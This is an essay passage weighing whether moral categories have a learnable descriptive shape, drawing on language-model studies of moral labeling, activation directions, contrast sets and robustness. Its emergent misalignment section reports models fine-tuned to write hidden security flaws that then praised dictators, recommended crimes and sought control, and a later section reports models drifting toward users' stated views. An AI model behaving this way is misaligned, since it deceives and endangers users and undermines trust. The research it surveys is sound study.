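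Take three claims: that it's rude to read a friend's diary, that it's rude to open a colleague's letters, and that it's rude to water a neighbour's plants. Suppose the labels are true, true and false, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other two. The score is 3 × ln 0.9, or about −0.3. If we change the labels to true, false and true, each might have a probability of only 0.3, for a score of −3.6. The first set is better because its score is higher. The search starts with a few random labels, changes them one at a time, and keeps changes that raise the score. It occasionally accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.

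Alizadeh and his colleagues compared the coherence method's labels with human labels that the search had never used. On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, the method was at least 81% accurate with every model, including the smallest Llama model, which did barely better than guessing when asked directly. Models fine-tuned on human labels matched the coherence method or did slightly worse. On four parts of the ETHICS dataset, with 1,024 items each, human labels had an advantage over the coherence labels, but it disappeared on most tasks when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the coherence labels.

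The gains varied by subject. On everyday moral judgments, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model. On the dataset's utilitarianism questions, which are about which of two experiences is more pleasant, the same two models reached only 60%.

Some of these figures may overstate the method's performance. Both datasets had been public for years, so the pretraining text may have included some of the items with their answers. The researchers also say that the human-label comparison started from chat models, so it differs from the coherence method in more than the labels.

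Even so, the experiment suggests only that the last stage of training may not need human verdicts. The claims contain words like "rude" and "wrong", which the model learned to use from people. If we replaced "rude" with an invented word such as "blick", the search could still find a coherent set of labels, but it might sort the claims by whether they involve paper. Alizadeh and colleagues mention earlier work that found this problem in methods based on consistency alone, since irrelevant features can satisfy the constraints. They also note that their method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the pretrained model.

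We can't measure how irregular a moral category is by counting the labels a language model needs in fine-tuning, because every use of moral words in pretraining is also an example. A few hundred labels, or none, may be enough to indicate which of many familiar distinctions the researchers mean.

If a language model judges new acts from descriptions without evaluative words and agrees with insiders, that is still evidence of a pattern, wherever the model learned it. This leaves open whether an outsider could have found the pattern without the insiders' conversation.

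### Moral directions inside the models

Researchers have also looked for moral categories in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer of the network produces thousands of activations for a text, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the points for texts about cruelty tend to lie to one side of the points for other texts, the line from the average of the other texts to the average of the texts about cruelty gives a direction for cruelty. Researchers can then score any new text by how far it lies in that direction.

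In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which a well-known theory in psychology treats as the foundations of morality. They found the directions using about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by the foundation they expressed. In all seven pretrained models, all five directions separated posts with the matching label from posts without it.

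The separation was sometimes slight. The researchers report that a post with the label would outscore a post without it more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, measured at the layer where each direction worked best. This is good evidence that pretraining alone produces some moral structure, but the result falls far short of a direction that picks out all and only the texts about unfairness.

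Preference training and other later stages changed this structure but did not create it. They strengthened the care direction in one Llama model and weakened all five directions in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added, so the directions affect the models' answers.

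Other studies suggest that the directions for different moral foundations are distinct but share a common moral component. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measured the cosine between these directions in the OLMo family of models. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.26 for moral foundations and 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

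That component may not be purely moral. According to *Value Entanglement* (2026), some models conflate moral goodness with good grammar and economic value. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a direction for stance, roughly approval or disapproval, in 14 models. Adding it changed how the models evaluated moral, other normative and purely descriptive material. Adding a separate direction made the models more likely to describe any item as a moral matter, but didn't selectively change their judgments of moral items. Recognizing a moral question and judging it therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms in these models. Delphi's verdict on soy milk looks less odd if it reflects general disapproval, which covers allergies as well as cruelty.

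### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that after 6,000 examples of the flawed code, a model would praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course.

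Flawed code and praise for dictators have no obvious descriptive feature in common. Someone with moral concepts can see that both are bad, and the models' behaviour changed as if they grouped the two similarly. The security-course control shows that the code itself didn't cause the change, since the difference was in the apparent purpose of providing it.

One explanation is that the models already had a representation of bad conduct in general. The persona study found a small set of directions that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on different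 narrow datasets end up with nearly the same direction, and that training finds a broadly bad model more easily than a narrowly bad one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds a possible reason from the same line of research, which is that the broad solution has more influence on predicting pretraining text.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. They found no general misalignment direction that carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. In their tests, the best predictor of how badly a model would answer a question was the question's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between this distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always got worse answers. On this account, the model behaves more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, using similarities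 it learned in pretraining, than like someone who has decided to be bad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later get bad answers.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a more deflationary explanation, that training on insecure code wears away the models' earlier training in good behaviour. If so, the models might just be losing a trained tendency that covered both code and politics, rather than extending a concept of badness from one to the other.

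*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that supporters of different explanations used different models, data and training methods, so their results don't yet show which explanation is right. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. This difference makes a single switch from good to bad unlikely, though the different kinds of misbehaviour could still share a component.

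### What a direction for "bad" would be

If researchers found one direction that separated bad acts from others very reliably, it could look like the descriptive shape that the thesis denies. This is because the condition "this text scores above 2.5 in this direction" contains no moral words, and a computer can check it.

But the direction is simple only in the model's own coordinates. A model with a direction for "bad" has built something like the feature G in the truth-telling example, which gave the verdict by itself. The rest of the rule is in the billions of weights that turn words into activations, so a full statement of the condition would have to include them. Anyone who counts a long learnable boundary as a real similarity can still call this a shape, but the single direction adds little to their case, because a network trained to output verdicts will usually have such a direction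 near its output, whatever the category is like.

Another interpretation is that the direction represents an evaluative concept that the model learned from insiders. The steering experiments give this some support, since changing the direction changes verdicts on many subjects. McDowell's followers could easily accept it, since a model that learned from millions of people who grasp "cruel" might have acquired their sense of which acts are alike.

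Finally, the direction might track harsh wording instead of bad acts, since writers describe bad acts with harsh words. Steering can't rule this out, because adding harshness would also push the model towards condemning things. A better test would describe a cruel act in the flat style of an office memo and a kind one in violent language. If the direction followed the act rather than the wording, it would be closer to a concept. Experiments that reword moral cases are also relevant.

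The findings so far suggest that each of these interpretations is partly right. A general stance direction that also responds to descriptive material is hard to equate with wrongness. But harsh wording doesn't easily explain the security-course control, because the code was nearly the same in both versions.

### A model pretrained without evaluative language

Every model in these experiments was trained on text containing people's moral verdicts, so the results can't show what an outsider with no prior exposure to such verdicts could learn. The obvious remedy is to pretrain a model on text without evaluative language and then teach it a moral word from a limited number of verdicts.

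Researchers could remove every passage that calls something cruel, unfair, kind or wrong from a large collection of text, then pretrain a model on the rest. They would pretrain a second model on the same collection after removing an equal amount of text at random. They would then give both models the same verdicts on acts described in neutral words, first 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and test them on new kinds of act at each stage. To measure how much harm comes from removing any family of words, they could also pretrain a third model on text without words for what is funny or painful.

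Removing the right text would be difficult. If a filter missed one use of "cruel" in a thousand, 100,000 of the 100 million uses in the earlier example would remain. Text can also convey a moral evaluation without moral words. "The jury convicted him" and "she never spoke to him again" both show what somebody thought of an act. If the researchers removed such sentences too, they would lose facts about how people react that even a visiting anthropologist could observe. They would therefore learn more by training several models, each with a stricter filter than the last, and seeing where learning became harder. Even with the strictest filter, writers' choices of which facts to record would still tend to reflect what people care about.

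Researchers have used parts of this method for other purposes. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying it. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), models whose training data had been filtered to remove material related to biological weapons remained ignorant of the subject even after a good deal of further training on it. These experiments show that filtering can change what a model can learn later. But Longpre's filter removed abusive language itself, whereas the moral test would keep descriptions of abuse and remove condemnation of it.

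Guarini's network comes close to the test because it had no pretraining text, but it had only a short list of features that he had chosen. Alizadeh and colleagues took the opposite approach, removing the human labels and keeping the pretraining text. The missing experiment would keep the labels and a broad knowledge of the world, but remove moral discussion from the pretraining text.

If the filtered model needed ten times as many verdicts as the randomly reduced one but eventually matched it on new kinds of act, McDowell's outsider could learn the category given enough examples, and the pretraining verdicts would only have made learning faster. If the filtered model levelled off well below the other on "cruel", while a model trained without words for pain caught up on "painful", that would be better evidence for the shapelessness thesis than intuitions about what an outsider could do. Supporters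 of the thesis would still have to show that the filter hadn't removed ordinary facts that matter to cruelty.

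## How learned moral judgment fares on new cases

Existing models can also provide evidence about shapelessness if researchers test them on cases unlike their training cases. The main rival to the shapelessness thesis is the view that moral categories are irregular but learnable. Both views predict that a classifier will do well on new cases that closely resemble its training cases, since loose generalisations are enough for that. Both also predict that it will have trouble when a small descriptive change reverses the verdict, as when the person hearing a lie turns out to be a hunter.

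If "cruel" has an irregular descriptive shape, more training examples should reduce a classifier's errors on reversals, which are cases where a feature that usually counts toward cruelty counts against it. Practice with some sorts of reversal should also help with others. If "cruel" has no descriptive shape, more examples of familiar kinds should help little, because the next reversal may depend on something that mattered in none of the earlier ones.

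A single low score doesn't show which of the two views is right. Suppose that 2% of ordinary cases lie close to the correct boundary, and that a classifier makes all its mistakes on them. If it is 99% accurate overall, it gets only half of these close cases right. So a classifier can score almost perfectly on ordinary cases and no better than chance near the boundary, even when the category has a descriptive shape. If the category does have one, the earlier sample bounds imply that about ten times as many examples are enough to cut the overall error to 0.1%, and the classifier would then get at least 95% of the close cases right. If the category is shapeless, accuracy on the close cases should barely improve.

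### Contrast sets

Researchers test classifiers with contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. They change a few words of a test case so that the correct verdict reverses, then check whether the classifier's verdict reverses too. The two cases lie on opposite sides of the correct boundary, so the classifier's verdicts on them help show where its own boundary lies.

Scores on a contrast set are easy to misread. If a classifier that judges all the original cases correctly ignores the edits, it will score 0% on the edited cases, not 50%, because each edit changes the correct answer. If it scores 50%, the edits changed its verdict about half the time.

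*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) presents contrast sets for Moral Stories, one of the datasets used to train Delphi. Crowdworkers wrote each story around a social norm, with a situation, an action and a consequence. The dataset's creators trained a classifier that reached 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald tested a replica, which got about 99.55% of the ordinary test cases right, and then gave it edited stories.

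| What Fitzgerald changed | Should the verdict change? | Edited cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders | no | 324 | 100% |
| The social norm attached to the story | no | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that hints at a verdict | no | 328 | 71.7% |
| A fact in the story | yes | 188 | 51.6% |

Some of the changes of fact were only three to five words long. In one story a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes. The classifier got only 6 of the 23 stories with a changed object right, so it usually kept the old verdict. It did better when he changed the setting, getting 25 of 35 right.

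This was a small project and a runner-up for a prize on an AI alignment course. Fitzgerald himself decided which edits reversed the verdict, and he built his classifier on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With 188 cases, chance could easily have moved the 51.6% by seven points in either direction.

The low score fits the shapelessness thesis, but it fits the rival view equally well. Candy cigarettes contain no tobacco, a difference from real ones that anyone can state without moral words. Fitzgerald expects that training on more changes of object and wording would make the classifier more accurate. That experiment would be more informative than the low score. If training on changed objects also improved accuracy on changed occupations, the classifier would be learning something general about which facts matter. If it improved accuracy only on changed objects, however much training the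 classifier had, the shapelessness thesis would look more plausible.

Evaluative wording also misled the classifier. When Fitzgerald inserted a false statement that somebody had behaved morally, such as by shooting a man over a parking space, accuracy fell to 77%. With subtler hints, it fell to 59%, but some of those hints may also have changed the facts. He points out that "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that the person had an easy chance to donate them, while "throwing away children's clothes" does not, so a classifier that changed its verdict there wasn't clearly making a mistake.

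### The ETHICS scores

The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has an ordinary test set and a harder one. On everyday moral judgments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model correctly judged about 90% of the ordinary cases and 63% of the hard ones. Averaged over all five parts of the dataset, the best model scored 71% on the ordinary set and 48% on the hard one. In three of the parts, a model got credit only if it judged a whole group of related sentences correctly, which lowers the averages. The researchers also filtered out cases that were easy for other models when they built the hard set, so some drop in accuracy was almost guaranteed.

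Models have improved a great deal since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that Delphi already handled small changes of context better than the models in the ETHICS study did. The 96% that Alizadeh and colleagues obtained from a Mistral model in January 2026, without human labels, was on the everyday judgments in ETHICS.

But high scores on ETHICS are now weak evidence of how well a model judges new cases. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues warn in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that language models are starting to reach the top of the scale on older moral benchmarks, and that the test items may have been in their training data. They cite a benchmark whose test items change, on which models did much worse than expected. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found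 that most checked whether models matched human judgments on carefully selected scenarios.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Many recent tests of language models make changes that should not affect the verdict, such as rewording a dilemma. The claim that moral categories are shapeless doesn't predict how models will do on these tests, because the act stays the same. But the tests measure how much a model's verdicts vary for reasons unrelated to the act, and we need to know that before we can attribute its errors to the category's shapelessness.

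*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested four open models on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, using 16 formats. One change was to relabel the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The most consistent model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave the same answer in every format for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The other three did so for at most 1.3%.

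Requiring 16 identical answers is a strict test. If a model had an independent 20% chance of changing its original answer in each of the other 15 formats, it would be fully consistent on just 3.5% of dilemmas. But some models' answers barely depended on the content of the dilemmas. When Oh and Demberg swapped the order of the two options, a small Mistral model changed 78% of its choices, because it tended to pick the same label whatever the option said. They also asked the models to choose between killing some pedestrians and sparing them. The models were highly accurate on these questions across formats, so they could follow the instructions when no values conflicted.

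Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the moral decisions of language models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study, as described in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and 285 Americans faced the same 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than the people did. In a second study with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which the people did not. Such a model might answer "no" both when a user asks whether to report a colleague and when the user asks whether to keep quiet.

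In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The posts dated from early 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts, and the researchers counted how often the verdicts changed.

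Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about as often as verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again (4% to 13%). Changing the point of view, such as by retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. Still, a change of narrator may be somewhat relevant, because there is more reason to suspect that a story is one-sided when it comes from someone involved in the quarrel than when it comes from a bystander.

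Whether the models had to give the verdict or the explanation first also affected their verdicts. The researchers varied this order and also moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. The verdicts under these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time.

Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025), in *Can We Trust Them?*, gave 24 models variations of 70 ethical vignettes and found that the larger models were generally more consistent. Average scores can stay stable even when single answers vary. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing all 18 items of a questionnaire hardly changed the average scores of eight recent models, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new averages. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times, and averaging over many answers cancels out much of the variation that the studies of single verdicts count.

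### New considerations in a conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four more capable models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday dilemmas and half choices that an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a simulated user described the situation, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

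In some conversations the user talked about the weather, which rightly did not affect the models' advice. In others the user added a relevant fact that another language model had written to push against the advice so far. For example, a user who has been advised to expose a resort's unethical practices replies that there is no wifi and that they are leaving in two hours. Such facts moved the final advice on the everyday dilemmas in the right direction by as much as 0.66 on average. Claude's advice moved less than the other models' advice, by up to 0.4. On the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's advice moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured the action.

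Of these tests of recent models, this one comes closest to a contrast set, and the models did much better than we would expect from Fitzgerald's classifier. They distinguished relevant additions from irrelevant ones across 200 situations. But nobody had established the correct advice after each addition, so we can't say how often the models changed their advice too little or too much. Some additions were also practical obstacles. Having no wifi may prevent someone from exposing the resort that evening, but it doesn't make exposing it wrong.

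When the user gave the reasons for and against an action in separate messages, however, the same models leaned towards whichever came last. Reversing the order flipped the recommendation between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases across the four models. Order had no significant effect when both reasons came in a single message. Three of the models also shifted towards the view the user had expressed, by up to 6.5% on average, while Claude showed no significant shift.

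These studies provide little evidence about unfamiliar *kinds* of case. The Reddit posts were new, but the pretraining text is full of similar quarrels with relatives and flatmates. The dilemmas about AI agents are less familiar, but they had been public for up to two years when Tennant and her colleagues used them.

### The comparison with non-moral tasks

Models are also less accurate on contrast sets for tasks unrelated to morality. Gardner and colleagues made these sets for ten language datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Models did worse on the edited cases than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets.

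The usual explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts, meaning features that go with the correct answer in the collected data but don't determine it. Suppose 98 of 100 training stories about cigarettes describe something wrong. A classifier that condemns any story containing the word "cigarettes" will be right about 98% of the time on test stories about cigarettes written by the same crowdworkers, but it will also condemn a harmless story about candy cigarettes. A film-review classifier that relies on the word "predictable" will likewise misread a review that calls a film "anything but predictable". Both classifiers have learned the habits of the people who wrote the data, so we can learn little about the category from their failures. Galatolo and colleagues similarly argue that a language model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations.

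Even the best current models are less reliable on easy non-moral questions than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many objects are in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer consistently well across repeated attempts and variants.

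Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The same applies to moral questions, so a model that looks inconsistent about dilemmas may just have an ordinary error rate and be scored strictly.

The effects of spreading a dilemma over several messages also resemble effects found in non-moral tasks. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did up to 40% worse on tasks with checkable answers when users supplied the necessary information bit by bit. They also cite order effects in mathematical reasoning. A model that gives too much weight to the last message would do so whether or not the message was about morality.

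An accuracy drop on moral contrast sets supports shapelessness only if it is larger than the drop for non-moral categories of similar difficulty. None of the studies above made that comparison. Fitzgerald used only moral stories, and Kelly and colleagues asked no moral questions. Their 85.8% is not comparable with the 13% to 22% of reversals that Tennant and colleagues found, because 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from errors in visual perception, and each of its questions has one plain answer. Oh and Demberg compared hard dilemmas with easy choices, but both were moral. Their result suggests that models have trouble when considerations are closely balanced, which would apply equally to a close judgment about which of two candidates is better qualified.

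Väyrynen's dilemma was about whether shapelessness is peculiar to evaluative words. The earlier proposal to have insiders label the same stories as cruel, painful and funny could also test this with contrast sets. For each word, researchers would edit a different set of stories so that the word no longer applied. They would match the three sets for the number of words changed, insiders' agreement about the edited stories, and the classifier's accuracy on the originals. This comparison wouldn't be very expensive. If the true accuracy on edited stories were 85% for "painful" and 75% for "cruel", about 250 edited stories for each word would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

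Researchers should then repeat the test after training on more examples. If the gap closed, that would suggest that "cruel" is only harder to learn. The rival view would be much harder to defend if the gap remained after training on a hundred times as many examples, including examples of other kinds of edit.

### Errors and disagreements

All these tests need correct answers to score the model against, but people often disagree about what is correct in new cases. Suppose 95% of insiders give the majority verdict on ordinary stories but only 75% do on the edited ones. A program that always predicted the majority verdict correctly would still score 20 points lower on the edited stories if it were scored against randomly chosen insiders.

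Disagreement about the labels probably doesn't explain Fitzgerald's result. If the majority rejected one in ten of his labels, a program that always predicted the majority verdict would still match the other 90%. Its score would fall to 51.6% only if the majority rejected almost half of his labels, and few people would insist that handing out candy cigarettes is as bad as handing out real ones. But we can't rule out disagreement as the cause of a drop of 10 or 20 points without asking several insiders about every edited case.

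Some apparent disagreement comes from how researchers record the answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort the models' free-form advice into five verdicts, and the two people chose the same verdict 66% of the time. When the only question was whether the advice blamed the narrator, they agreed 89% of the time. Insiders can also be inconsistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites experiments in which people's moral judgments shifted with the wording of a question and the order of the scenarios. A fair test would therefore also give people the reworded cases, and count a model's reversals as a special weakness only if the model reversed more often than people did.

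Tennant and colleagues tested models for consistency, which doesn't require an answer key. They chose dilemmas about which reasonable people could differ, and compared each model only with itself. They liken a model whose verdict depends on the order of the reasons to a calculator that gives different answers for 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. If every dilemma has exactly one correct answer, at least one of two opposite verdicts on the same facts must be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict reversed in 22% of cases, so on that assumption at least 11% of its verdicts in these comparisons would be wrong. But if both options are sometimes permissible, as seems likely for such dilemmas, a model could recommend each on different occasions without being wrong.

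A model's moral judgments can be consistent without being correct. A model that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned from its own judgments of its moral arguments. After this training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of highly ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But when the researchers presented conflicts from each side in turn, it took the narrator's side both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of the problem.

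Researchers could instead keep only the cases on which, say, nine out of ten insiders agree. This gives a clean answer key but makes the test easier, because it removes many of the cases closest to the boundary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often on posts where the model had low confidence in its answer or assigned no blame. A test restricted to clear cases would miss most of that instability.

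The classifier could instead predict how insiders will divide. If 60% of them call an act cruel, the best prediction is 60%, and a classifier that predicts 95% is wrong even though it picks the majority's side. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger language models closely follow people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas but apply them almost without exception, whereas people's choices are more graded. By predicting the division, we can distinguish a bad prediction from a divided community, but we still can't determine whether the 60% are right, which matters because the shapelessness thesis is about which acts really are cruel.

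Insiders may need years to reach a settled view on an entirely new kind of case, so researchers could test models on kinds that were new in the past. They could train a model only on text written before some practice existed, such as keeping patients alive on ventilators, and ask it about cases on which people have since come to agree. If it did much worse on these than on non-moral questions that arose from the same inventions, it would have failed where defenders of shapelessness expect an outsider to fail. The researchers would still have to check that the community had applied its old moral concepts to the new cases and hadn't changed those concepts.
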